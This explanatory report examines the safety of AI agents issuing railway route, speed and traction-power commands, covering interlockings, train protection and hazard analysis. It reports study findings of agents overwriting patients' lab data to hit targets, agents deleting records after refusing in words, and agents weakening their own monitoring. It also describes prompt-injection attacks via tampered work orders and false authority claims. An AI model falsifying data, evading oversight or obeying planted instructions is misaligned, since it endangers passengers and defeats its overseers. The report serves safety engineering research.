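# Safety of AI agents that control railway signalling, train speed and traction power

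## What would an AI agent control on a railway, and what stands between it and the trains?

Railways direct their trains from control centres. A controller (called a signaller or dispatcher in some countries) decides which train goes first at a junction and requests the track for it. An electrical operator, often in another room, switches the traction power, which is the electricity that reaches trains through substations and overhead wires or a conductor rail. Software that follows fixed rules has long done much of the routine work. An AI agent would instead be built on a learned model, such as a large language model, and would choose and issue commands itself. It could request routes, set speeds or open a substation's breakers.

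Each of these commands passes through other equipment before it reaches a train, and some of that equipment will block a dangerous command whoever sent it. How safe an AI agent could be on a railway depends largely on which equipment does this and which merely passes the command on.

### From the timetable to the brakes

Suppose a passenger train is running late behind a slow freight train. The timetable was fixed months earlier and doesn't cover this situation, but traffic management software can help. Such software takes in data from various systems, identifies where trains will conflict and produces plans to avoid it, according to *Command, Control and Signalling* (2025), a paper by Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR). In this case, the new plan sends the freight train into a loop, a short parallel track, so that the passenger train can overtake.

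To carry out the plan, a controller or a program requests a route, which is a defined path from one signal to the next with its points (the movable rails that steer a train from one track to another) set and locked. A controller typically does this by selecting signals on a screen. The request goes to the interlocking, the safety system that rejects any route conflicting with one already set or with an occupied track. The interlocking moves the points, locks them and clears the signal only if there is no conflict.

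According to Bloomberg's *Century-Old Signals Hold Back Advance of AI Trains in Germany* (2026), levers, cranks and wires installed in 1899 did this job at Mühldorf am Inn in Bavaria until the end of 2025, and nearly a fifth of the German state railway's interlockings are still mechanical. An AI agent could operate a mechanical interlocking only through the person who pulls the levers.

Once the signal clears, the train has a movement authority, which is permission to run to a stated point. A driver may read it from signals beside the line. On lines with the European Train Control System (ETCS), the cab receives it as data on how far and how fast the train may go. ETCS is the European standard for automatic train protection (ATP), the safety system that brakes a train that exceeds its permitted speed or is about to pass the end of its movement authority. *A review of artificial intelligence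 in train driving and control* (Xie and Yang, 2025) describes how it works. Trackside equipment sends the train the track data, any temporary speed restrictions and the position of the train ahead. The onboard computer uses these and the train's own braking rate to calculate a protection curve, and continuously compares the actual speed with it. If the train goes too fast, the computer sounds an alarm, then applies the service brake, then the emergency brake.

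On trains with automatic train operation (ATO), which drives the train within limits enforced by ATP, an agent could set speeds by changing the plan that ATO follows. It would probably not work a throttle from the control centre. Europe's Rail, the European Union's rail research partnership, has developed a generator that translates the current traffic plan into Journey Profiles and Segment Profiles, the data ATO uses to drive the train, and has validated it in a laboratory. A bad speed instruction could reach the train this way, but ATP would still enforce its limits.

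ATP relies on the braking capability entered for the train, and ORR warns that if this figure is too high, the system can no longer supervise speeds and stopping points safely. The main concern is freight trains, whose make-up changes from trip to trip. Not every line has full ATP. Most of Britain's main lines rely on the Train Protection and Warning System, which covers the higher-risk signals and junctions, the most critical speed restrictions and the approaches to buffer stops. ORR says this system removed about 85% of the risk from trains passing red signals. Bloomberg reports that in Germany, ETCS covered 683 of more than 33,000 kilometres at the end of 2025, and the rest depends on older national systems. The equipment that protects trains from an agent's errors therefore varies between lines, sometimes within a single journey.

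### The parallel chain for traction power

Electrical commands take a different path, through a remote monitoring and control system called SCADA. The operator works from a screen that shows the substations and the sections of wire they feed. SCADA carries each command to the substation, where local equipment opens or closes a circuit breaker, a switch that can interrupt a very large current. This cuts or restores power to the section of wire, and SCADA sends the breaker's new position back to the control room.

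The substation has its own protection, which works independently of the control room. Relays trip the breaker when they measure a fault current, and interlocks block certain switching sequences, such as connecting a live section to earth. These devices protect the electrical equipment and the people who work on it. Route requests are checked against the positions of trains, but power commands generally are not, so a command to switch off a section that has no fault will usually go through even if trains are on it.

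### Which links are safety systems

Engineers grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), which runs from 1 to 4 and limits how often a function may fail dangerously. SIL 4 is the strictest. ATP typically has to reach SIL 4, as Xie and Yang note, and main-line interlockings normally meet the same grade. Traffic management, route-setting programs, ATO and SCADA screens do not have to. Functional-safety standards also apply to train supervision, but Xie and Yang call only ATP a core safety subsystem. A bad traffic plan delays trains, and the layers below it are meant to prevent anything worse.

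Those layers depend on a safe state, the condition to which equipment goes when it fails. A signal's safe state is red. ORR explains that such a failure controls the immediate risk by stopping trains. It also leaves passengers sitting in stationary trains, so railways switch to degraded operation, running trains under instructions and with reduced protection until someone repairs the fault. ORR considers this inherently less reliable, because few engineering controls remain and safety depends on people following procedures and communicating well. A wrong-side failure removes protection instead of stopping trains, and ORR gives the accident at Clapham Junction in London in December 1988 as an example. Traction power has no safe state as simple as a red signal, since losing power can itself put people in danger.

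An AI agent would normally sit among the links that are not safety systems, for two reasons. The evidence that SIL 4 demands is far easier to assemble for a few thousand fixed rules than for a learned model. It is also cheaper to leave approved safety equipment alone. Lamm, Parrilla Ayuso and Díaz Serrano (2025), in *D48.1 Autonomous Route Setting (AnRS) conceptual studies*, a design study for Europe's Rail, place their route-setting system as middleware between traffic management and the interlocking, and want the existing interfaces to carry on unchanged so that railways can retrofit it. (Another passage of the study describes automatic route setting as integrated into the interlocking. That would be a much harder thing to approve, and their own architecture does not do it.)

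In that position, an agent has roughly the powers of a controller. It can make any request a controller can, the interlocking will reject the same requests it would reject from a controller, and the agent also inherits the controller's overrides unless someone removes them. Field-level interlocks and platform-level checks can both protect against its mistakes. A field-level interlock is a fixed-rule protection close to the equipment, such as interlocking, train protection or a breaker interlock, that acts regardless of who sent the command. A platform-level check is part of the software through which the agent acts, and runs before the command reaches the railway's systems. Railways already have field-level interlocks, but whoever installs an agent has to write the platform-level checks.

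### Fixed rules and learned behaviour

Interlockings have received requests from machines for decades through automatic route setting (ARS). Lamm and colleagues cite a 1998 conference paper on a version built into a traffic management system. A typical ARS program tracks each train by its number, looks up its destination in the timetable, checks that the track is available and requests the route as the train approaches. If two trains need the same junction, priority rules determine which goes first.

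Lamm and colleagues distinguish automation from autonomy by three criteria. An autonomous system is given a target but no prescribed way to reach it, can work for long periods without human intervention, and keeps learning. An automatic system applies predefined rules and needs people to handle exceptional cases. Lamm and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the systems now under discussion in the rail sector are highly automated at best, since people still supply knowledge before or during operation.

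The interlocking treats requests from ARS and from a learned agent alike, but the difference matters a good deal to the people responsible for the system. When ARS makes a poor request, an engineer can find and correct the rule that produced it, and expect the same inputs to give the corrected result next time. A learned model contains no such rule, and a correction for one situation may not carry over to the next. A learned agent would also be most useful in exceptional cases, where ARS hands the decision back to the controller.

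### Grades of automation

Public discussion of "driverless" railways uses the grades of automation (GoA), a scale defined by the International Electrotechnical Commission. Xie and Yang give its levels as follows.

| Grade | Who accelerates and brakes | Staff on the train |
|---|---|---|
| GoA0 | Driver, on sight, without supervision by the system | Driver |
| GoA1 | Driver, under continuous supervision by the system | Driver |
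| GoA2 | System | Driver in the front cab, watching the track |
| GoA3 | System | An attendant, but no driver in the front cab |
| GoA4 | System, which must also detect hazards and support emergency management | None |

The scale measures only the driving of the train. Lamm and colleagues point out that it excludes train planning and signalling. A metro can therefore run at GoA4 with a simple fixed-rule program setting its routes, and an AI agent could in principle set routes for manually driven trains.

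Sources disagree on whether GoA4, the top grade of automation, is in use on main lines. Xie and Yang write that main lines around the world use both GoA3 and GoA4. Lamm and colleagues find no GoA4 operation on main lines, and their examples are mostly metros, including Copenhagen's M3 and M4 and the Sydney Metro. The trials of 2026 fit Lamm and colleagues' account better. Europe's Rail's *D38.4* (2026) reports that engineers in the Netherlands retrofitted a passenger train for GoA4 and tested it in an operational railway environment under the existing lineside signalling. Europe's Rail's *FP2* project page describes tests of automatic driving, remote driving and obstacle detection at a test facility in Bologna, and a 2026 campaign with an experimental vehicle on a regional line in Czechia. All of these automate the train, but the interlocking still sets its route at the request of a controller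 or a program.

### The European study of autonomous route setting

AnRS, the system proposed by Lamm and colleagues, is therefore the closer match to an AI agent in a control centre. It would use live data to decide on routes. It needs two things that railways mostly lack today: an "environment capturing system" of trackside sensors that detects whether the track is clear, and an information manager that gives every component the same picture of the situation.

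The study describes a local architecture for places without central traffic control, such as depots, shunting yards and remote lines. A train entering the area sends its identification number. AnRS matches the number with a real-time timetable plan and picks from a library of predefined routes, all within the area of one interlocking. Neighbouring AnRS units and the trains exchange information and adjust the plan between them. The study also includes a global architecture for the whole network, but presents it only as a diagram and lists as an open issue how the separate units would communicate and coordinate their decisions.

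Two worked examples show where learning would be used. When two trains approach a passing loop in the same direction, the local unit needs only simple rules to give priority to the train with the higher maximum speed and send the slower one into the loop. At a busy junction with trains from four directions, the unit would use "a trained logic" and weigh the drawbacks of each possible train order. The study suggests that if communication fails, a unit might reroute trains by coordinating with other AnRS units. This is the weakest part of the proposal because the coordination itself depends on communication, unlike the older fallback of a red signal.

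Lamm and colleagues reviewed 3,614 occurrences between 2002 and 2023 in a European accident database to find out what AnRS should be good at. They linked 80 directly to the operation of the interlocking, narrowed these to ten collisions and five near misses, and examined three in detail. None of them involved an AI agent.

On 17 June 2008, a controller in northern Sweden took over a desk whose graphical display did not show the trains' true positions. He let a shunting movement run to a siding. Half an hour later, the driver of a passenger train called from a red signal. The display showed nothing on the line, the signal would not clear, and the controller gave spoken permission to pass it. The driver saw that the points ahead were set towards the siding and stopped on them. The supervisor of the shunting movement, who was heading for the same points, noticed the train and also stopped.

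At Rybnik Towarowy in Poland, on 19 May 2019, a signaller told a locomotive driver to ignore a signal that prohibited shunting and sent him to track 309 instead of 308. The driver coupled up to a set of empty wagons, believing they were the freight train he was to push. When the real freight train left, its driver told him to go full ahead, and the empty wagons ran into its side at about 10 km/h. Three of them derailed. The third case, at Bolna in Norway in May 2022, was another near miss. A controller set the points for a passenger train while the last wagon of a freight train still stood within them, and the passenger train had to use emergency braking. The study had only a first notification from an open investigation, which does not explain why the controller was able to move the occupied points.

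Lamm and colleagues conclude that a separate check on the controller's work would have helped in each case. That is plausible, but it supports using a monitor more than a route setter. In Sweden and Poland, the dangerous movement began with a spoken instruction to pass a signal at stop. A system that sends requests to the interlocking plays no part in such an instruction. It could have helped only by keeping a more accurate record of where the vehicles were and getting somebody to look at it.

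The next planned step was a prototype in the laboratory of Indra, a Spanish technology company and partner in the study. The plan calls for a faithful simulation of tracks, trains and interlocking. It must always give the same output for the same input, cover rare failures as well as normal running, and re-enact the three accidents. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the EU's record of the project's work in 2024, the partners had by then defined the use cases and finished planning the test.

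### Advice, monitoring and live authority

Most other AI systems on railways do not issue commands. In monitoring, a model analyses equipment data and people decide how to respond to its warnings. Bloomberg describes software that looks for anomalies in the roughly one billion data points that a German high-speed train produces each day, and Xie and Yang cite a neural network that predicts faults in ATP equipment. The worst that such a system can do directly is miss a fault or raise a false alarm.

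When a model gives advice, it proposes an action and a person carries it out. In *A Driver Advisory System Based on Large Language Model for High-Speed Train*, Luo, Xun and colleagues (2025) built an assistant for Chinese drivers who face a technical fault. They start from a case in which a driver lost traction before a neutral zone, a stretch of line without power that trains have to coast through. The mechanic on board was too busy to answer him in time, and the train stopped in the zone. The researchers fine-tuned a small language model on 10,100 questions and answers about railway law, rules and technology, which raised its accuracy by about 10% on average. The model still invented details, so they added a search of reference documents. They tested the assistant on 300 questions and on simulated faults. It does not operate the controls, but a driver short of time may not check its advice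 carefully.

*RailSched* (2025) is closer to the controller's work. It resolves timetable conflicts, such as two trains too close together at a station, by trying strategies from a library. A language model can optionally help choose among them. On real railway data, it did 85% better than expert-designed solutions in the hardest scenario. The test was offline, and the system produces a timetable, which is two links above the interlocking in the chain of control.

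Live authority means that the system's commands take effect without a person's approval. The closest thing to a census comes from road traffic, where *Large Language Models in Transportation Systems Management and Operations* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 127 reports on language models in road traffic and urban transit up to August 2026. Of these, 97 describe offline or simulated tests, and one describes a limited live pilot. In that six-week trial, a model planned the traffic lights at ten intersections in alternate weeks. Experts had to approve its routine plans and supervised its changes during incidents. The review found no case of sustained routine operation.

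None of these works describes a language-model agent with live authority over railway routes or traction power. Such an agent could still exist, because the survey by Li and colleagues leaves out main-line railways, and a railway or its supplier can run a pilot without publishing anything about it. Spain is planning an AI agent. Bloomberg says AI in Germany could eventually coordinate many trains at once, slowing one and giving priority to another.

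## How could an AI agent come to give an unsafe command?

Without operating experience of AI agents on railways, engineers would have to work out in advance what mistakes the agents could make. One established method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which grew out of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's work. It treats an accident as a loss of control, meaning that the system left its safe limits, whether or not any part broke. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) recommend STPA for AI because older methods look mainly for broken components, while an AI system can work exactly as its developers trained it to and still create a hazard.

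An STPA study starts with the losses to prevent, such as passengers' deaths, and the hazards that can lead to them, such as a train on a track where people are working. The engineers then draw the control structure, which shows who sends commands to whom and what information comes back. An agent's commands would go through the interlocking to the signals and the train, and information would come back from track detection. For each command, the engineers ask when it would be unsafe. Finally, they look for causes in the agent, the equipment that carries out its commands, the railway itself and the sensors.

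### Four ways for a command to be unsafe

A command can be unsafe in four ways. The agent may fail to give a necessary command, give a harmful one, give one at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or end one too soon or too late. The table applies these to the three commands an agent is most likely to send.

| | Set a route | Set a speed | Open a breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary command not given | A train with smoke on board waits in a tunnel because the agent requests no route to the next station. | A driver reports a buckled rail, and the agent sends no speed restriction to the trains behind. | An overhead wire falls across a road without drawing enough current to trip the relays, and the agent leaves it live. |
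| Harmful command given | The agent sends a train onto an empty track where people are working. | The agent sets 120 km/h through a site with a 40 km/h limit that nobody has entered in the ATP data. | The agent cuts power to a crowded train in a tunnel, and the ventilation stops. |
| Wrong time or wrong order | The agent sends off a freight train with an over-wide load before the train on the next track has passed. | The agent tells a train to slow for a washed-out embankment when it is already too close to brake in time. | The agent opens the breaker only after a repair crew has started work on the wire. |
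| Stopped too soon or held too long | The agent holds a route over a level crossing for so long that people walk round the lowered barriers. | The agent lifts a storm speed restriction in the first lull, while gusts can still bring down trees. | The agent recloses the breaker while firefighters are still beside the wire. |

Unless somebody has already blocked the track, an interlocking would normally accept every route request in the table, because it has no data on smoke, over-wide loads or people on the line. An agent may also fail to send a command that is needed, and a check on commands would then have nothing to examine. In *Grid-Agent* (2025), several language models had to clear overloads and voltage problems in a simulated power grid. Disconnecting customers' load made up only 3% of the actions taken by the small model GPT-4.1 nano, which may explain why it did worse in scenarios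 that required disconnection.

Most of the experiments on causes also come from other fields. *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 publications on industrial agents built on large learned models. Three quarters described prototypes or early validation, and only 9.1% offered evidence from deployment. The limitations they reported most often included invented or unstable output and slow responses. The error rates below come from simulated power grids, a simulated nuclear control room, robots and office software. Railway research has so far produced designs and simulations, but no measured rate of unsafe commands from a language-model agent.

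### An outdated picture of the railway

Trains keep moving while a language model works out its answer. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of language models in control systems, treat the answer time as a delay in the control loop. If the model takes τ seconds to answer, a command that arrives at time t is based on data from t − τ. The command stays in force until the next one arrives, at least τ seconds later, when the data behind it are at least 2τ old. With an answer time of ten seconds, the data are then at least twenty seconds old, and a train at 160 km/h covers nearly 900 metres in twenty seconds. Du and Chan would therefore let the model adjust only goals and limits, every few seconds or minutes, and leave the fast control to a certified system. ATO and ATP already divide the work with the control centre in roughly this way.

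The interlocking checks the track at the moment of a route request, so the delay matters more for things the interlocking doesn't check, such as whether a repair crew has left.

An agent can also keep following its old plan after it receives new data. *STT-Arena* (2026) tested language models on tasks whose surroundings changed halfway through. One dominant failure was to continue with the old plan, and in one case a model kept retrying a route after something had blocked it. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) changed the commands themselves in mid-task and counted how often a model repeated one that no longer worked. Qwen 3.6 27B did so 3.67 times per task, Claude Sonnet 5 2.33 times and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.93 times. When the test combined this change with other difficulties, the figure for Claude Sonnet 5 rose to 5.32. A railway agent would face the same problem after a resignalling project renumbered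 the routes.

An agent can have the latest information in its memory and still fail to act on it. In the hardest tasks of *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the text retrieved from the agent's memory contained the correct, most recent value in 55 episodes, but the agent acted on that value in only 30 of them.

### A false picture

An agent that acts quickly can still give an unsafe command if its data are wrong from the start. The most informative experiment on this concerns the power grid. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) simulated a local network with 26 solar plants whose owners asked to export more power. Some requests would have pushed the voltage over its limit, but an attacker had falsified the plants' reports so that the network appeared able to take more power. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. They could estimate the state of the network, predict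 the effect of a request and read customers' electricity meters, which the attacker could not alter.

A simple script that trusted the estimate carried out every unsafe request. Xia expected the agents to fail in the same way, but when false data was the only problem, none of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests broke the limit. They had read the independent meters in at least 89% of episodes without being told to, and they trimmed, refused or escalated the requests that did not fit. They were also cautious when nothing was wrong, releasing only 68 to 76% of the power they could safely have allowed.

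Errors in the records misled the models more often. The network's database listed a solar plant on the wrong electrical phase of the three, and the meters were mislabelled in the same way. Haiku caused violations in 4 of 23 unsafe requests, Sonnet in 1 and Opus in none. These numbers are too small to rank the models, but the same mechanism would apply to railways. If an asset register swaps two tracks, readings from the detectors on both will appear to confirm the error.

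An agent in a control centre would therefore need a source like the independent meters, such as a position report from the train itself, and would have to act on it. In 2008, the Swedish controller arguably had such a source, a signal that would not clear, but he authorised the driver to pass it.

### Invented facts and identifiers

Language models sometimes make up a plausible answer when they lack information. *Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) describes an agent that assesses whether a new power plant or large customer can connect to the grid. During development, somebody asked how much load one point in a standard test network could take. The model DeepSeek-R1 answered about 127 megawatts without running the tool that calculates the limit. The correct figure was 3.9 megawatts. In later tests with a handful of similar questions, neither DeepSeek-R1 nor DeepSeek-V3 made up a number, even with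 the special protections switched off. The case therefore shows that the error is possible but is little evidence of how often it occurs.

The agent in the same project also made things up in less conspicuous ways. It sometimes started a study with assumed values when the user had left out a parameter, and it invented details of earlier results instead of looking them up. It also presented calculations from the same conversation as "historical studies". In the main benchmark of 50 scenarios, DeepSeek-V3 chose the right tool in 84% of cases. Many of the other 16% were harmless requests for confirmation that the agent didn't need.

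The most dangerous detail an AI agent could make up on a railway would be one that looks correct. An interlocking rejects a request for a route that doesn't exist, but it accepts a wrong track number if that track is real and empty. The human error at Rybnik Towarowy began with a confusion between two neighbouring tracks.

Reference documents, which Luo and colleagues added to their railway model to reduce its inventions, help, but a model that has the right facts can still choose the wrong action. *Physical Agentic AI* (2026) tested language models that assign tasks to several robots. Without a register of what each robot could do, the plans became unrealistic. With the register, the plans improved, but 23 to 29% of the tasks the planner sent out were still unsafe.

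### A target pursued past its limits

Railways measure punctuality, so an agent would probably have a target for it. If a trackside sensor indicated an overheating axle, stopping the train for an inspection would badly hurt that hour's punctuality figures. To meet its target, the agent could classify the reading as a sensor fault and let the train continue, especially if no written rule forbade this.

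In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of behaviour in 40 simulated workplaces. Nearly half were in healthcare and five were in logistics and industry, but the study does not single out transport. In one scenario, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 met the medical criteria. The model Minimax-M2.7 dismissed the other 25 patients' laboratory results as data entry errors and overwrote them. The researchers ran each scenario in two versions, one that ordered the agent to reach the target and one that only made clear how much depended on reaching it.

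The rate of serious violations varied widely among the twelve models. Claude Opus 4.7 committed none in 80 runs, while GPT-5.5 committed them in 21.2% of its runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in 43.8% and Grok 4.20 in 62.8%. Newer versions were not reliably safer. GPT's rate rose from 6.3% in version 5.1 to 21.2% in version 5.5, so a railway that updated an approved agent's model could not assume that the old test results still held. These rates do not predict behaviour in daily work, because the scenarios were designed to tempt the agents and other language models judged the runs without human verification. The rates may be too low in one respect, since the agents had explicit rules to follow, and on a railway some limits would be known to every controller but not written down.

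When the researchers later showed the models their own violations, most models recognised most of them as unethical. An older experiment found the same gap between words and actions within a single task. In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, to delete a patient's record "just for fun". Some refused in writing, then opened the database and wrote code to remove the record. The study used only four tasks, and its models are long out of date, but newer systems still have the wider problem. According to ABC News, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that its own agents had weakened the monitoring meant to supervise them.

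Yu, Carroll and Bentley also found agents that got stuck. In one harmless task, an agent correctly calculated an average profit, then repeated the same calculation until it ran out of turns. If an agent in a control centre did this, trains waiting for its next command would not receive one.

### Instructions lost in a long task

An AI agent could give an unsafe command because it has lost an earlier instruction. For example, a controller might tell the agent at 8 a.m. to keep electric trains out of platform 3 because the overhead wire is damaged. The agent then handles hundreds of trains by noon. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the software around it periodically replaces older text with a summary, which developers call context compaction. If the summary leaves out the instruction about platform 3, the agent may request a route there for an electric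 train, and the interlocking will set it because the platform is empty.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured this effect with seven models in 1,323 episodes of general office-type work. The agents never broke the rule while it was in view. After compaction, they broke it in 30% of episodes on average and 59% in the worst case. They committed no violations when the summary kept the rule, but broke it 38% of the time when the summary left it out. These figures imply that roughly four summaries in five lost the rule. Local policies were affected about eight times as much as general safety norms, because the summaries tended to keep whatever the agent needed to continue its task. An instruction about platform 3 is a local policy of this kind.

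Besides taking a forbidden action, an agent may skip a check that the user had required, such as a call to the repair crew before the power comes back on, as *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) points out. Better summaries may not be an easy fix. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) compared several methods on long tasks with leading models, and none consistently did better than the agent's ordinary summary, even when the software saved the full text in a file. Chen had more success with the simpler measure of keeping the rule permanently outside the summary, which works for rules that somebody has marked as important beforehand.

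### Two agents and one piece of equipment

A railway might use one agent for routes and another for traction power. The route agent checks that a section of wire is live and prepares to request a route into it for an electric train. Before it sends the request, the power agent opens the section's breaker for maintenance. Each agent acts correctly on the information it has, but the train enters the dead section and coasts to a halt. The interlocking will not prevent this, because the track is free.

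Computer scientists know this as a gap between the time of a check and the time of the action. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, studied it in agents that manage computer systems, where other users may alter a file between the agent's check and its command. An agent can also repeat a command that has already taken effect because the reply was lost. Zheng and colleagues argue that blocking every command whenever something has changed would be too crude, because many changes are irrelevant. On a busy railway something changes every second, but only the particular facts that made the command safe need to still be true when it takes effect.

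Railway research on this question uses agents that learn by trial and error in a simulator, not language models. *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* (2026) trained several such agents to dispatch and route trains in Flatland, an open-source railway simulator. It counts deadlock as a failure, meaning that a train cannot move for the rest of the run, for example because trains have blocked each other. Real trains in a deadlock would stand safely at red signals, but the delay could lead controllers to resort to degraded operation. The paper describes reliability under real conditions as an unsolved question.

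Language-model agents may be poorly prepared for this kind of coordination. Henkel and colleagues found that the share of systems able to negotiate was 39 percentage points lower among language-model agents than among older industrial agents. The STPA framework of Barrett and colleagues does not yet cover systems with several AI agents, and nobody appears to have measured how often two agents would clash over the same railway equipment.

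### Instructions planted in what the agent reads

A useful agent would read work orders, fault reports, suppliers' notices and transcripts of radio calls. A language model receives all of these as text, as it does its instructions, and cannot reliably tell the two apart. Somebody who can write into one of these documents can therefore try to give the agent orders, an attack known as prompt injection. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) gives an example from the power grid in which a tampered work order tells the agent to open a heavily loaded line to clear a diagnostic code. The resulting command has the correct format and names real equipment, so it passes a format check. On a railway, the work order could name a substation breaker.

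In the same paper, 84% of the commands proposed under attack were unsafe, but they came from a random generator, not a language model. Rafy had programmed the generator to choose unsafe commands at that rate to test a protective check.

In *NRT-Bench*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured how often attacks succeeded against AI agents in a simulated nuclear control room. Five agents, all running on the same model, played the operating crew. An attacker could send them up to ten messages in a session, posing for instance as a regulator, manager or supplier, and adapt each message to the crew's reaction. An attack succeeded if the plant lost one of its six critical safety functions, such as cooling.

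The researchers replayed 149 recorded attacks against four models. The attacks succeeded in 8.7% of sessions against Claude Haiku 4.5, 11.4% against GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.5 35B, and 12.1% against Gemma 4 26B. No attack defeated all four models, but 50 defeated at least one, so a railway that replaced one model with another would remove some weaknesses and introduce others. In a separate test with new attacks, the success rates were 23.7% against GPT-5.4 mini and 37.5% against Claude Haiku 4.5. False claims of authority worked best. The models are small and the plant existed only as text, so these percentages can't be assumed to hold for a railway. However, railway controllers also rely on messages from people they cannot see.

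The stronger models in Xia's experiment did better. A planted note stated that verification was not required. Of 29 unsafe requests, Haiku 5.5 approved two in full without reading any meters, Sonnet 5.5 approved one after reading twelve meters in the wrong places, and Opus 5.5 approved none. However, the experiment used one fixed note, so it did not test an attacker who tries again after each refusal.

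For railways, the risk has so far appeared in a design document. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026) proposes that a language model help signalling engineers edit the track data used by ETCS. The model suggests a change, a program tests it against formal rules, and an engineer confirms it. The remaining risks listed in the paper include instructions planted in the engineer's input and errors that no rule covers. A false gradient or speed limit that passed the checks would be worse than a bad route request, because it would weaken ATP itself.

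## What happens when an agent requests two conflicting routes?

An agent that requests two conflicting routes will get only one of them. Existing equipment handles this mistake better than almost any other an agent could make. *Driving Efficiency & Resilience to Human Error* (2019), a paper on checking signalling data, describes preventing the signaller from setting a conflicting route as a fundamental role of interlocking. Interlocking blocks an agent in the same way.

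In a small example junction, lines A and C converge at one set of points and continue as a single shared track to B. Trains run only towards B. Signals A and C stand on the two lines before the points, and signal B stands at the end of the shared track. The points connect the shared track to line A in their normal position and to line C in reverse. A passenger train is approaching on line A and a freight train on line C, and an AI agent requests a route for each.

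### The control table

Signalling engineers list the conditions for each route in a control table, also called an interlocking table. The table also serves as a legal agreement between the railway and its contractors, according to *Experience using Coloured Petri Nets to Model Railway Interlocking Tables* (2014), a study from Thailand. The table for this junction could look like this.

| | Route A–B | Route C–B |
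|---|---|---|
| Position of the points | Normal | Reverse |
| Track that must be clear | Junction, shared track, overlap beyond signal B | Junction, shared track, overlap beyond signal B |
| Route locked out | C–B | A–B |
| Flank protection | Signal C at red | Signal A at red |

The overlap is a stretch of track beyond a signal that the interlocking keeps free in case a train brakes too late and passes the signal at red. Signals A and C stand far enough from the points for an overlap to fit in between. Inside stations there is often no room for this. The overlap then runs through the next points, and the interlocking locks them as part of the route (Pachl, 2021, in the university textbook *Railway Signalling Principles*).

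Flank protection keeps vehicles on a neighbouring track from running into the side of a train. At this junction, signal C protects the train coming from A by staying red. Pachl considers a signal sufficient only against vehicles that have a driver. If the railway parked wagons on line C, it would need either a second set of points to steer a runaway onto another track or a derailer to force it off the rails before the junction.

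Tables grow quickly as the layout gets larger. Pachl's example junction has five sets of points and twelve routes, and each route locks out at least seven of the others. One entry in the table names a route 11-A1, which does not exist at that junction and should presumably read 11-B1. Engineers in Thailand used to check contractors' tables by hand, which was slow, labour-intensive and prone to errors, according to the Thai study.

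### The rules as logic

Eriksson (2026), in *Why does it fail?*, a paper on tracing errors in interlockings, reduces the central rule to one line: a signal that shows green must lead into a safe route. A route is safe if it is locked, its points are in the right position, no train occupies any part of it and no conflicting route is locked. Two routes conflict if they share any section of track. For signal A, with → for "only if", ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the rule becomes:

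green(A) → locked(A–B) ∧ normal(points) ∧ clear(A–B) ∧ ¬locked(C–B)

Another rule keeps the points from moving under a train, or in front of one that has permission to cross them:

move to reverse(points) → clear(junction) ∧ ¬locked(A–B)

A full set of rules would also cover overlap and flank protection. The rule for signal A forbids an unsafe green but never requires a green. Eriksson points out that a signal that stayed red forever would pass the test, even though it would be useless.

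### The first request

The agent first requests route A–B, naming only signal A as the start and signal B as the end. Transport for NSW's *Signalling Control Systems* (2011), an Australian specification, describes how an interlocking built from relays, which are electrically operated switches, handles the request. The interlocking accepts it if no conflicting route is set and the points are either in the normal position or free to move there. Once it has accepted A–B, it rejects C–B, even if the points are still moving.

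A motor drives the points to normal, and a mechanical lock holds their blades in place. Contacts detect when the blades have arrived and the lock has engaged. The interlocking also checks that no train occupies the track as far as the end of the overlap. Many railways detect trains with track circuits, which send a current through the rails. A train's axles short-circuit the current, so the section shows as occupied. A broken wire also makes the section show as occupied, so this fault stops trains instead of hiding them. Signal A turns green only when all the conditions hold.

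The signal returns to red as the first wheels pass it, and the interlocking releases the route behind the train, often section by section. According to Pachl, a section that releases separately must be longer than the largest gap between two axles, because it could otherwise appear clear with a wagon standing across it. Pachl adds that the sections must release in the order the train leaves them. A track circuit can momentarily fail to detect a moving train, so the Australian relays require the section over the points to show as clear for a full second before the points can move.

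### The second request, two seconds later

Two seconds after requesting A–B, the agent requests C–B for the freight train, perhaps because a new forecast changed its plan. The two routes need the points in opposite positions, and the control table also excludes the combination, so the interlocking rejects the second request and the freight train waits at signal C. The result would be the same if two agents sent the requests at the same instant, because the Australian control panel registers only one button at a time.

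The Australian system does not store the rejected request. If the route cannot be set within about a second, the signaller has to request it again once the conflict has gone. The signaller can tell that the request has failed because the lamp in the button flashes and then goes out. An agent needs the same information in its input, because if it assumed its request was queued, it would leave the freight train standing. Repeating the request automatically would not help much, because the route would set as soon as the passenger train had cleared the junction, even if the agent's reason for wanting it no longer applied.

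The agent also has to find out why a signal is still red. According to Pachl, the interlocking may have rejected the route or accepted it but failed to complete it, or the system that keeps trains apart on the line ahead may be holding the signal at red. If another train is in the way, the agent only has to wait, but if the points have jammed, somebody has to go and look at them.

### Cancelling a route in front of a train

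The agent now cancels A–B to let the freight train go first, but the passenger train is so close that its driver has already seen the green signal. The signal changes to red at once, but the train may not be able to stop before reaching it. If the interlocking released the points at the same moment, they could move under the passenger train, or the freight train could get a green signal into the passenger train's path.

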